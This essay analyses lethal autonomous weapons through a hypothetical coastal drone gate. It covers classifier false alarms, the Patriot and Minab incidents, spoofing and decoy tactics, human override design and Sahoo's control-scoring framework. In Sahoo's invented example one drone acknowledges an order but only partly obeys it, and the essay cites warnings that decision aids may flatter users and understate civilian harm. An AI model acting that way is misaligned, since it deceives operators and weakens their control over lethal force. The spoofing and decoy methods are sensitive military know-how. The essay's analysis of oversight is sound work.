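Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and so save civilian lives even if they are imperfect. He does not claim that machines can answer all these questions, but he gives six reasons for expecting them to do better than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when unsure. It could have better sensors, feel no anger or fear, combine information faster, and report violations by the soldiers beside it. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to fit new information into a picture already formed. Arkin counts this among the likely causes of the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

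He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, for instance by kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

These figures cover only the human side of the comparison, since there was no robot to survey, and they come from a counterinsurgency. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin expects ethical robots to be useful in wars between states and in narrow, well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily". He lists recognising targets and wounded fighters among the unsolved problems, and supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. A fair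 test would compare the machine with soldiers doing the same task in the same setting.

Much of the misconduct in the survey consists of people breaking rules they knew or should have known. A gate can help a great deal with that because its checks are not affected by anger or by the belief that a rule applies only to other people. So Arkin could be right that constrained machines would kill fewer civilians, even if an "allow" from the gate does not establish that an action is lawful in a hard case.

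Sparrow distinguishes three standards of accuracy for recognising surrender: what soldiers actually achieve, what we may reasonably expect of them, and near-perfect accuracy. Whether it is enough for a machine to do better than soldiers depends on which standard applies. Someone who mainly wants fewer deaths should accept a machine that matches soldiers' actual accuracy, but anyone who thinks each surrendering person has a right not to be attacked will want at least the accuracy we may reasonably expect of soldiers, because sending a robot doesn't reduce what the attacker owes that person.

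### Narrow settings

Commanders can also avoid the hard questions by limiting where and against what a system operates. If no civilians or civilian objects are near enough to be harmed, there is no civilian harm to weigh against military advantage. Zając thinks this is true for most naval targets, almost all aerial ones, and in some deserts, jungles and polar regions. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Vestner suggests ROE that require operators to refer situations nobody anticipated to a higher commander.

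This is the most convincing of the replies, because it lets a simple rule give the right answer, but it holds only if the setting stays as the commander described it. The coastal watch shows that a naval setting may easily contain civilians, as most of the 120 vessels are fishing boats. The coalition could declare the area closed, but a fisherman who ignored the notice or never received it would still be a civilian. A warship alone in mid-ocean, with no civilians nearby, can also surrender by lowering its flag.

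Limiting the targets also has drawbacks. Sparrow considers weapons that attack only other uncrewed systems, or only forces that are firing at the time. The first kind would not need to recognise surrender, but there would be little reason to build it. The second kind would not need to either, because people who are shooting have plainly not surrendered, but it could never act before the enemy fires.

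### Deciding beforehand

A commander can instead do the weighing before the mission. In Zając's version, the commander decides how much civilian harm a particular target would justify, and the weapon attacks only if it estimates that the harm will be below that limit. Zając extends the idea to a "price tag" for each kind of military equipment in a conventional war of attrition. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, supports this approach, arguing that a weapon's use must be lawful given what is known when somebody deploys it.

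This keeps the evaluation with a person who knows the plan and leaves the software only what it can do well. It might also reduce bias, because a pilot who wants a strike to go ahead may skew the estimate. The approach assumes that the target's value stays the same until the attack and that the limit reflects what the commander cares about. Under a limit of 0.5 expected deaths, for instance, an even chance of killing one fisherman counts the same as a 1% chance of killing all 50 people on a ferry, although many commanders would not consider the two equal.

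The value of a target can also change. If the coalition moves tonight's landing to another port at 06:30, a limit set at 06:00 is too generous. Zając replies that a pilot or submarine crew out of contact might also act on obsolete orders. The comparison is partly fair, but a pilot may notice that the enemy has abandoned the target, or refuse to go on when the harm looks appalling. The law also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, so the duty to judge continues after take-off. On the coastal watch, a commander should set each limit for one target and a short period, and it should lapse when the plan behind it changes.

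### A limit from logic

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, try to prove that a machine cannot always do the right thing. They describe four dilemmas about a runaway trolley. In one, every choice harms somebody. In another, the right choice depends on a future change of mind, and in a third, it depends on a hidden fact. They acknowledge that humans cannot solve these three either.

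In the remaining dilemma, an engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch and hands over its full code. A robot guard must release her if the software is safe, and detain her if any input would make the software send a train towards workers on the track. Although the full code determines the right answer, no program can find that answer in every case.

The proof uses the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop. Suppose a program *A* could always determine this correctly. Somebody could then write *A′*, which takes any program, uses *A* to determine whether that program stops when given its own code, and does the opposite. Given its own code, *A′* would stop if and only if it ran forever. This is a contradiction, so *A* cannot exist.

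Englert and colleagues then build switch software around any program *B* and input *y*. The software runs *B* for as many steps as its own input is long, and endangers the workers if *B* has stopped by then. So:

*some input makes the switch dangerous if and only if B stops on y*

A guard who always judged such software correctly could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

In the railway case, the standards agree and the obstacle is computation, so the case shows more than that human rules conflict. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (Spiegel, 2024) gives an example of real conflict. One ethical theory requires a rescue robot to save the larger group, while another requires it to give everyone an equal chance of rescue. Humans have not resolved that disagreement, so it is unsurprising that a program cannot satisfy both theories.

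But the result has little bearing on launching a missile, because it concerns a guard that must judge every possible program. Englert and colleagues accept that the cases it fails on might be rare and artificial, and they make no claim about whether a human guard would do better. The coastal gate has a much smaller task, because it can wait for a forbidden command and block it without having to predict whether the mission software will ever send one. The result matters more to anyone who has to approve the mission software from its code alone. For them, Englert and colleagues sensibly propose that the supplier provide a proof that a computer can check, so that buyers can reject software that comes without one.

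The questions about the fisherman, the wounded man and the speedboat are difficult because people have not agreed on the answer or because the answer depends on things outside the rules, not because they are halting problems.

### When a stricter gate does harm

When nobody can say exactly where lawful attacks end, the drafter can make the gate stricter so that it blocks more of the doubtful ones. This prevents more unlawful attacks, but it also blocks lawful ones, including some that would save lives.

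Suppose at 08:00 the minelayer fires a machine gun at a coalition rescue boat 8 km offshore. The drone could stop the attack, and self-defence would probably justify it. But Borrin's coastal rule denies any launch within 10 km and, as encoded, has no exception for self-defence. The gate would be carrying out government policy if Borrin's government had considered this case and accepted the result, but if the drafter forgot it, the gate would be preventing a defence that nobody meant to forbid.

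An exception for boats that are firing would fix this example, because a camera can detect firing. It would not cover the speedboat with the fuel drums, which may explode without ever firing a shot. Covering that boat would require an exception for hostile intent, which the gate cannot judge. Arkin's advice to hold fire when in doubt works best if the robot is the only thing at risk, and is much less attractive when a ship's crew or a ferry full of passengers depends on the robot.

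Borrin could let its officer declare self-defence and have the gate accept the declaration. The 10 km limit would then be only as reliable as the officer's decision in those 80 seconds. Borrin could instead keep the limit absolute and rely on the ship's own guns. Either choice may be reasonable. In both cases, the team should also test the gate on cases where the right verdict is "allow", because a gate that denied every launch would pass a test of only forbidden attacks.

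## Wrong decisions from wrong inputs

The gate on the coastal drone checks only labels and measurements. Even if Arden's and Borrin's rules were flawless and settled every hard legal question, the gate would still allow an attack on a fishing boat if the data described it as an enemy naval vessel confirmed by both camera and radar.

### How many hostile labels are false

Suppose that 10,000 vessels cross the area over about 83 watches, and 100 of them are valid targets. Suppose also that the classifier labels as "hostile" 95% of the valid targets (its sensitivity) and 1% of the other 9,900 vessels (its false-positive rate). It then labels 95 valid targets correctly and 99 other vessels wrongly, so about 51% of its hostile labels are false.

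It is easy to read a 1% false-positive rate as meaning that 1% of hostile labels are wrong. But the rate is a share of the harmless vessels, which outnumber the valid targets by 99 to 1. If *p* is the proportion of valid targets, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

*share of hostile labels that are false = (1 − p)f ÷ [(1 − p)f + ps]*

Overall accuracy hides the problem. This classifier labels 98.96% of the vessels correctly, but a program that labelled every vessel harmless would be correct for 99% of them. A supplier's claim of "99% accuracy" would therefore be no reason to lower the High risk rating for the misidentified fishing boat in the hazard log.

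An area rule can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose the gate allows attacks only in the waters where the enemy lays mines, and this excludes 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct labels. About 20 false labels and 86 correct ones remain, so about 19% of the labels that pass the rule are still false. The number of valid targets that escape also rises from 5 to about 14.

Even if 80% of harmless vessels stay outside the minelaying waters, the rule excludes 80% of the false alarms only if the classifier is equally likely to mislabel a harmless vessel inside and outside them. It may well be more likely to mislabel those inside, because it tends to mislabel boats hauling pots, and these boats may prefer the same shallow water that suits mines. If the rule excluded only 30% of the false alarms, about 45% of the remaining hostile labels would be false.

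### The Patriot incidents

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait and killed both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Tornado was descending towards its base after a mission. Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other features, including whether they answered an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. The Tornado's descent matched the stored profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them, and the object did not answer the IFF challenge. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

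The British board found that the Patriot crew had complied with their rules of engagement. So did the American investigation, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The track had met every criterion for a missile, but it was an aircraft with a broken IFF. The board thought a power failure was the most likely cause of the IFF failure, and the cockpit may have shown no warning of it.

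The IFF challenge to the Tornado was also a weaker check than it seemed, because the lack of a reply was already one of the criteria for classifying the track as a missile. The same fault therefore supported both the classification and its apparent confirmation. The crew had little other information to check against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace, and nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode.

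The Tornado's loss involved flawed rules as well as a wrong input. The board criticised the classification criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. It also found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. The criteria were conventionally programmed, so a system can misidentify an aircraft without using machine learning.

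Two days later another Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, and the following week a Patriot missile hit a US Navy aircraft, according to SpaceNews. The Register (2004) reported that the navy pilot, Nathan White, died while returning to his carrier. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the three incidents and still called Patriot's missile defence in the war a "substantial success". The incidents are compatible with that assessment because how reliably a system detects missiles is a separate measure from how often it mistakes aircraft for missiles.

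### When the setting changes

Patriot's criteria were too general for Iraq, but a trained classifier may be too closely fitted to the places where engineers tested it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes this as brittleness, an often rapid decline in performance outside the training conditions, even when a person would consider the difference irrelevant. In the paper's example, engineers train a weapon's AI on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe. If they keep adjusting it to perform well there, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training included them. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how large the decline would be.

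Even a small decline in accuracy matters when valid targets are rare. If a new type of fishing gear raised the coastal classifier's false-positive rate from 1% to 3%, about 76% of its hostile labels would be false.

The labels can also become less reliable even if the classifier doesn't change. Suppose the coalition sinks most of the minelayers, so that only 20 of the next 10,000 vessels are valid targets. With the original error rates, about 84% of hostile labels would then be false. Officers who learned to trust the label during the worst weeks of minelaying would have less reason to trust it afterwards, and nothing in the gate's rules would show the change.

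### An outdated record: the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials say it killed more than 150 people, including around 120 schoolchildren.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe US forces were responsible for the attack on the school, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. US forces had intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but they did not adequately verify it. They had also failed to update their targeting intelligence or to confirm that the building was a military objective. The mission found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian, with no evidence of military use. It concluded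 that the attack was reckless and indiscriminate, and a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

In May, the head of US Central Command linked the impact to an American strike. The Pentagon had not published its own conclusions by late November, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026).

It is not yet clear whether AI contributed. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that Pentagon investigators had found an over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not published its report. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. Some staff expected it to flag outdated information, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays Bloomberg's story. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was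 no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

The UN findings alone show a weakness in any gate that relies on stored records. If the database lists a school as a military compound, a strike on it passes a test for military objectives. If nobody has added the school to the no-strike list, the strike also passes a test for protected sites. The gate returns the same answer whether an analyst checked the site yesterday or ten years ago. One fix is to store the date of the last check with every record and treat old records as "unknown".

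### False identities and positions

An enemy can also deliberately supply false facts by spoofing, which replaces a real signal with a false one. The gate processes the false signal as usual, whereas jamming removes the signal, so the gate detects a missing value and denies the launch.

Suppose the drone and a vessel are both 4 km from Arden's shore, and a false satellite-navigation signal shifts the drone's calculated position 3 km out to sea. Because the drone calculates the vessel's position from its own, the vessel also appears to be 7 km offshore. The gate subtracts its 50 m margin of error, gets 6.95 km and finds no breach of the 5 km limit. No reasonable margin would cover a deliberate shift of 3 km.

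Identity signals are easier to fake, because civil ships generally broadcast them without proof of origin. A minelayer could broadcast the name of a registered trawler. The enemy could also transmit a warship's signals from beside a fishing boat, hoping that the coalition attacks the boat, much as in Brutzman and colleagues' hospital ship scenario. The signatures on the rules of engagement do not authenticate these broadcasts.

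### Errors that the AI and its gate share

Separating the gate from the AI model does not protect against a false fact that both use. On the coastal watch, the ranking software ashore might take its list of enemy boats from the same database that the gate uses to check targets. If that database wrongly listed a fishing boat as an enemy, the software would move the boat to the top of the officer's list, and the boat would also pass the gate's check. The officer would see two systems agree, although both relied on the same entry.

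To find such errors, the team can trace each fact that the gate needs back to its origin and ask what single fault could mislead both the gate and the AI. On the drone, likely sources of such a fault are the camera, the navigation receiver, the clock, the map and the classifier itself. The record of influences that Palumbo and colleagues built into FORGE could do some of this tracing automatically, but only for events inside the system, so it would not show that two intelligence reports from different agencies came from the same informant.

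### Remedies and what they cost

The table applies three remedies to the same 10,000 vessels, without the area rule. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Correct hostile labels | False hostile labels | Share that is false | Valid targets without a hostile label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95 | 99 | 51% | 5 |
| Independent second sensor with the same error rates | 90 | 1 | 1% | 10 |
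| Second sensor that repeats half the false alarms | 90 | 50 | 36% | 10 |
| Higher confidence threshold | 80 | 10 | 11% | 20 |
| "Unknown" label for 1,000 doubtful vessels | 75 | 19 | 20% | 25, of which 20 go to the officer |

**Independent sensors.** A second sensor greatly reduces false alarms if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If half of the false alarms come from something that misleads both, such as a boat that looks like an attack craft, most of the benefit disappears. Two different kinds of sensor are therefore better than two cameras. Radar can also check the drone's position against the outline of the coast, and the gate can deny a launch if the radar and satellite positions differ by more than, say, 200 m. This makes spoofing less dangerous but lets the enemy block launches with a crude false signal. More sensors also add weight and cost, and requiring them to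 agree lets more minelayers through.

According to NDTV, the revised American targeting doctrine suggests that AI could compare target data from several platforms to corroborate it. That helps only if the platforms have not copied the data from one another. Some targeting experts propose an automated check against public sources such as Google Maps, which could flag a school not listed as one in a military database. An enemy could exploit this check by marking an ammunition depot as a school in those sources, so a mismatch should prompt human review rather than an automatic decision.

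**Provenance checks** establish where a fact came from, when, and what has altered it since. In spring 2026 US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relays a CNN story based on unnamed sources. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, and it wrongly identified parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the answer as a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked into the report's origin and stopped the operation.

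A required field stating "a chatbot produced this conclusion" might have prompted that examination much earlier. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the US military had no standard joint guidelines for catching them.

Checking origins takes time. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. If an analyst needed 30 minutes to recheck each target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or an eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. Software can do part of the work. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that after Minab, Palantir added a tool to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence, and that a person familiar with the matter said it had already found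 some. That does not show how many errors it misses. Allies may also refuse to reveal their sources, so Borrin's officer might see only that Arden considers a report reliable.

**Confidence thresholds.** At 06:40 on the coastal watch, the classifier gave the small vessel a score of 0.81 for "fast attack craft". Even if that score meant an 81% chance on the test pictures, it would mean a lower chance at sea if attack craft are rarer there. If half of the test pictures showed attack craft but only one vessel in 100 at sea is one, and each kind of vessel looks the same in both places, a score of 0.81 at sea means a chance of about 4%. The score would have to reach 0.99 before the vessel was as likely as not to be an attack craft.

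A threshold therefore has to reflect how common targets are in the area, which the coalition may know only roughly. In the table, raising the threshold cuts false labels from 99 to 10, but the system misses 15 more valid targets, some of which will lay mines.

**Abstention.** When the classifier is unsure about a vessel, it applies the "unknown" label from the fallback specification and leaves the vessel to the officer, who may still catch a minelayer this way. In the table, this happens with about 12 vessels per watch. The officer can easily review a minute of video for each, unless most of them arrive together before sunrise. Abstention does not help when the classifier is confident but wrong, as it often is with unfamiliar boats. The enemy can also send out a few dozen decoys that the classifier cannot identify, to keep the officer busy while a minelayer works elsewhere.

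## Human approval, escalation and override

When the classifier labels a boat "unknown" or the gate escalates a launch, the decision goes to a person. This counts as a control in a safety case only if that person would often catch the software's errors.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

ARI, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes its classification of human control from the defence scholars Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. A person may approve each action ("in the loop"), supervise the system with the power to stop it ("on the loop"), or be unable to observe and correct it in time ("out of the loop"). If nobody can correct the system in time, human control consists of the limits that somebody set beforehand. The forms differ most clearly in what happens if the person does nothing:

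| Form of control | Example from a coastal watch | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The officer approves every launch | The missile stays on the drone |
| Supervising with power to stop | The drone launches by itself, and the officer can divert the missile | The missile hits |
| Setting limits beforehand | The drone may attack any boat that it films laying mines before 07:00 | The drone attacks within those limits |

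When a drone can fire without approval under an officer's supervision, the officer has only part of the missile's flight to correct a mistake. The drone can divert the missile only during the first 15 seconds. If pictures and commands each take two seconds to cross the link, the officer has 11 seconds to notice the mistake and send the order to divert. Requiring approval before launch gives the officer more time because the drone waits for an answer, but a target such as a minelayer can keep laying mines during the wait.

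A mission can combine all three forms, so operators need to know which one applies at any moment. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. According to ARI, before the second loss of a friendly aircraft, a tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the system automatically engaged. The director either did not know it would do this or forgot. A safer design would make switching from approval to supervision a separate command and show on screen which form is in effect.

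### What approval needs

Approval is a real control if the officer would probably refuse a wrong recommendation. That takes five things:

- **Time.** The officer needs long enough to study the boat, its track and its surroundings.
- **Independent information.** Some of what the officer sees must be able to contradict the recommendation. A second screen that repeats the classifier's label cannot do that, but video from before the label appeared might show the crew lowering pots.
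- **Competence.** The officer must know how local people fish and which boats the classifier tends to mislabel.
- **Authority.** The officer must be able to hold a launch without first asking a superior.
- **Freedom to refuse.** If rejecting a target takes a written report and accepting it takes one button, tired officers will accept more targets. A commander who asks about every refusal and never about an approval has the same effect.

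Giving an operator more time does not make up for missing information. ARI says that the operator in the Tornado incident had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, while the British inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. The two figures may cover different intervals, but even a minute would have helped little because almost everything on the screen supported the wrong classification.

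### Forty cases an hour

With the error rates assumed earlier, the coastal drone refers about 12 "unknown" vessels to its officer in six hours, or two an hour. An operations centre that handled 20 such drones would receive 40 an hour. If each took two minutes to review, the centre would have 80 minutes of work every hour.

Forty boats an hour need review, but one officer can review only 30, so the queue grows by ten every hour. By the end of a three-hour watch, 30 boats are waiting and the next one will wait an hour. Two officers have 120 minutes between them each hour, and the reviews take 80 of those minutes, or 67% of their time.

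That sounds comfortable, but boats do not arrive at even intervals. If cases arrive at random and review times vary widely around the two-minute average, standard queueing theory gives the chance that a new case finds both officers busy. With *u* as the share of their time in use:

*chance of waiting = 2u² ÷ (1 + u)*

For *u* = 0.67, about 53% of cases have to wait, and their average wait is three minutes. About a third of all cases wait longer than the 80 seconds the speedboat with the fuel drums needed to reach the coalition ship. Urgent cases therefore have to be handled first, and some need a rule that a commander has approved beforehand.

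A centre with one officer could keep up with the work by cutting each review to a minute. But the gate requires the officer to watch a minute of video before any approval, which would leave no time to check the boat's earlier track or search for other vessels nearby. The gate does not measure these two checks, though they are among the most likely to contradict the label.

Suppose four of the 40 boats look hostile but are harmless, and the officer recognises 90% of these as harmless in two minutes but only half in one. With one minute per boat, the officer would misjudge two boats an hour instead of one every two and a half hours. The centre's records would look better than before, because they would show no backlog and a completed review for every boat.

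The alternatives also have drawbacks. More officers cost money and take time to train. With fewer escalations, a rule decides more of the doubtful cases, which puts either the fishermen or the ships that the mines threaten at greater risk. Whatever the centre chooses, a launch request that nobody answers should lapse. If silence counted as consent, officers with a long queue would end up supervising launches instead of approving them, without anyone having decided on that change.

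### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough. It can make an officer accept a wrong label or overlook a boat that the software did not flag. ARI cites research on time-critical decision aids finding that the bias grows as decision time shrinks, because people under pressure check less. A shorter review would then give the officer less time and also lead the officer to make less use of it.

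This evidence shows the direction of the effect better than its size. ARI relies on a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings and a 2012 review in a medical informatics journal, and gives no error rates from either. Its military evidence is mostly a history of air-defence accidents, which does not show how often crews correctly overruled the computer. Arden cannot estimate from this evidence how many wrong labels its own officers would accept.

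The share of approved targets that are harmless depends heavily on how often officers reject false labels. The classifier in the earlier example produced 95 correct hostile labels and 99 false ones. If officers accept every correct label and reject nine in ten of the false ones, about 9% of the boats they approve as targets are harmless. If they reject only half of the false ones, the share is about 34%.

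Arden could easily measure the effect in a simulator. Twenty officers would watch a video of a fishing boat with the boat unlabelled, and another 20 would watch the same video with the boat labelled "fast attack craft". If, hypothetically, two officers in the first group and nine in the second approved an attack, the label would have raised the approval rate from 10% to 45%. Arden could then test a remedy, such as making officers record what they think the vessel is before the screen shows the label.

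One good result would not remain reliable for long. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. They also describe confirmation bias, which makes officers more likely to accept a recommendation that matches what they already expect. An officer who has just heard that minelayers are active may be especially likely to believe a false "minelayer" label.

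### Options the officer never sees

The gate checks the launch an officer orders, but not how the officer chose it. Suppose the decision-support system responds to a minelayer by offering three missile attacks from different directions. The officer rejects two because they endanger a fishing boat, and picks the third. The gate correctly allows it, and the record shows a careful human decision. But the system never showed the officer two other available options, closing the channel and sending a patrol boat.

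Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". They warn that a system trained on a slightly mistaken objective may favour targets that are easy to confirm over those that matter more. Another may give its users the answers they want and understate the expected harm to civilians. If the gate uses the same estimate, it will allow the attack too.

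The display could always list "wait", "send the patrol boat" and "close the channel" as options, whatever scores the software gives them. It could also state how many vessels the filters have hidden and why. The system could store every full list, including the options it discarded, so that investigators can see what an officer might have chosen.

Random checks of low-ranked vessels would rarely catch a particular minelayer. Over the 83 watches in the earlier example, the classifier gives no hostile label to 9,806 vessels, five of which are valid targets. An officer who checked five of these vessels on each watch would see about 4% of them and would probably find none of the five targets. Such checks are more useful for discovering that the ranking is badly wrong overall.

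Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle, and one named person to be accountable for each engagement. At 40 targets an hour, three two-minute reviews of each target would take 240 minutes of work every hour, or 67% of six officers' time. Naming an accountable officer does not reduce that work, and without enough staff it may only identify the person investigators will blame.

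### Specifying an override

"Override" can mean stopping the system or making it do something that the gate has denied. Stopping should be easy, so any officer on the watch should be able to cancel a launch or divert a missile without giving a reason or asking for a second approval.

Lifting a denial needs much tighter limits. Commanders may not exceed the rules of engagement they receive, so an override cannot create an authority that those rules withhold. It can correct a fact that the gate lacks or has wrong. For example, the radar fails, the gate cannot tell whether other boats are near, and Borrin's rules deny the launch. The officer has just swept the area with the camera and seen only the minelayer. An illustrative specification for such cases might read:

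| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Effect | Replaces one missing or wrong fact, for one launch at one target |
| Who may use it | The officer on watch and a second officer from the same country; in self-defence, the officer on watch alone |
| What they must enter first | The corrected fact, its source and the reason |
| What it can never lift | The no-strike list; the coastal limit; Borrin's ban on foreseeable civilian harm; the checks that the rules are authentic and current; the need for empty water in which to divert the missile |
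| Duration | 60 seconds or one launch, whichever comes first; it ends if the link drops or the watch changes |
| Record | Names, time, the rule concerned, the gate's facts, the corrected fact and the video |
| Review | An officer from outside the watch, within 24 hours |

This override cannot lift Borrin's coastal limit, so it would not have helped the coalition rescue boat that came under fire. An exception for defending such a boat belongs in the signed rule, where commanders can test it before the mission, because an officer with 80 seconds to act is badly placed to rewrite national policy.

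The centre should also count overrides. If officers correct the same fact several times a month, a sensor or a rule needs repair, and the second officer may already be agreeing out of habit.

### The dispute over AI that starts an action

The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It also foresees AI initiating actions while a person monitors them, which would change the human role from approval to supervision. A new chapter goes further, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, and says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

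The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but does not provide any.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The official was describing present systems and the doctrine's new chapter is about future ones, so the two do not contradict each other. But the statement does not define "critical", and a commander can be in charge of every decision while choosing from a list that software has narrowed.

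Some critics want Congress to put human involvement into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules would require systems to allow human supervision, intervention or termination, and manual control, and to record the data and logic behind target selection. They would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

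O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the provision would keep humans in the kill chain even if the Pentagon loosened Directive 3000.09. However, the requirements, as the Arms Control Association summarises them, seem to allow a weapon to start an attack while an officer watches with a stop button. The bill might therefore ban unsupervised weapons but still permit the supervised ones that the doctrine foresees.

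The required manual mode also needs careful engineering. If it connected the officer's controls directly to the missiles, it would be an override with no limits. On the coastal drone, manual mode should cover steering and the camera and leave the gate in place.

ARI proposes giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive this minimum if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. ARI says that people need about three seconds to form even minimal awareness of a situation, and that their understanding improves until about seven seconds. Its sources are a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian report on identifying friendly forces, and neither task resembles working out whether a crew is laying mines or setting fishing pots.

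A five-second minimum would still stop weapons from firing faster than anyone could react, but it would let one officer approve up to 720 targets an hour. ARI accepts that time is not enough without training, a good display and a culture of scrutiny. The exemption also weakens the proposal, because it would probably cover missile-defence batteries like those in the Patriot accidents, which are ARI's strongest evidence and which it relies on heavily.

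The best argument for the doctrine's direction is that sometimes nobody can approve an attack in time, or at all. ARI calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a weapon that waits for an answer becomes useless. But it also quotes Scharre's view that in many applications a person can authorise targets without adding much delay. The coastal watch is one of these, since a minute's delay usually means at most one more mine. Defending a warship against several fast boats may not be, so the commander there has to set limits beforehand.

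Congress has not settled the matter. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the House narrowly passed its version of the bill in July, while Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include robust guardrails. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports that negotiations on a final text are continuing.

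### A score for human control

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes to measure human control continuously during a mission instead of asking whether a human is in the loop. The Agentic Military AI Governance Framework is meant for AI agents that interpret orders in ordinary language, make plans and use tools. It gives each of six measures a score from 0 to 1:

| Measure | What it captures |
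|---|---|
| Interpretation | How closely the agent's reading of an order matches what the operator meant |
| Correction | How much the agent's behaviour changes after a correction, compared with the change the operator wanted |
| Agreement | The largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's on any key assessment |
| Irreversibility | How much remains of a budget for actions that are hard to undo |
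| Contact | How recently the operator confirmed the agent's state |
| Group coherence | The share of agents that respond correctly and follow their last orders |

The overall Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six scores. This is sensible because five perfect scores and a zero would average 0.83, which counts as normal. Above 0.8 the mission continues, and from 0.6 to 0.8 operators check more often. From 0.4 to 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions. From 0.2 to 0.4 they may only protect themselves and hold position, with explicit authorisation for each action, and below 0.2 they enter a predefined safe state. Software outside the agents enforces these restrictions. Agents must also obey an operator's override even when their own evidence points against it, unless obeying would break a hard-coded safety limit.

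Nobody appears to have tested the framework. Sahoo illustrates it with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing and an enemy feeds them false sensor data. The commander tells them to ignore the false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The overall score falls from 0.92 to 0.58, then rises to 0.86 after the commander resets that drone's beliefs.

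The arithmetic in this example is not quite consistent. The correction score is the measured effect divided by a target, but the target is 1 at the start and 0.6 when the drone resists. With a target of 1 throughout, the overall score would have fallen to 0.40, on the border of the level at which each action needs authorisation. The irreversibility score is 0.71 after the reset, and spending from that budget only accumulates. An overall score of 0.86 is therefore possible only if the commander enlarged the budget, which the example does not mention.

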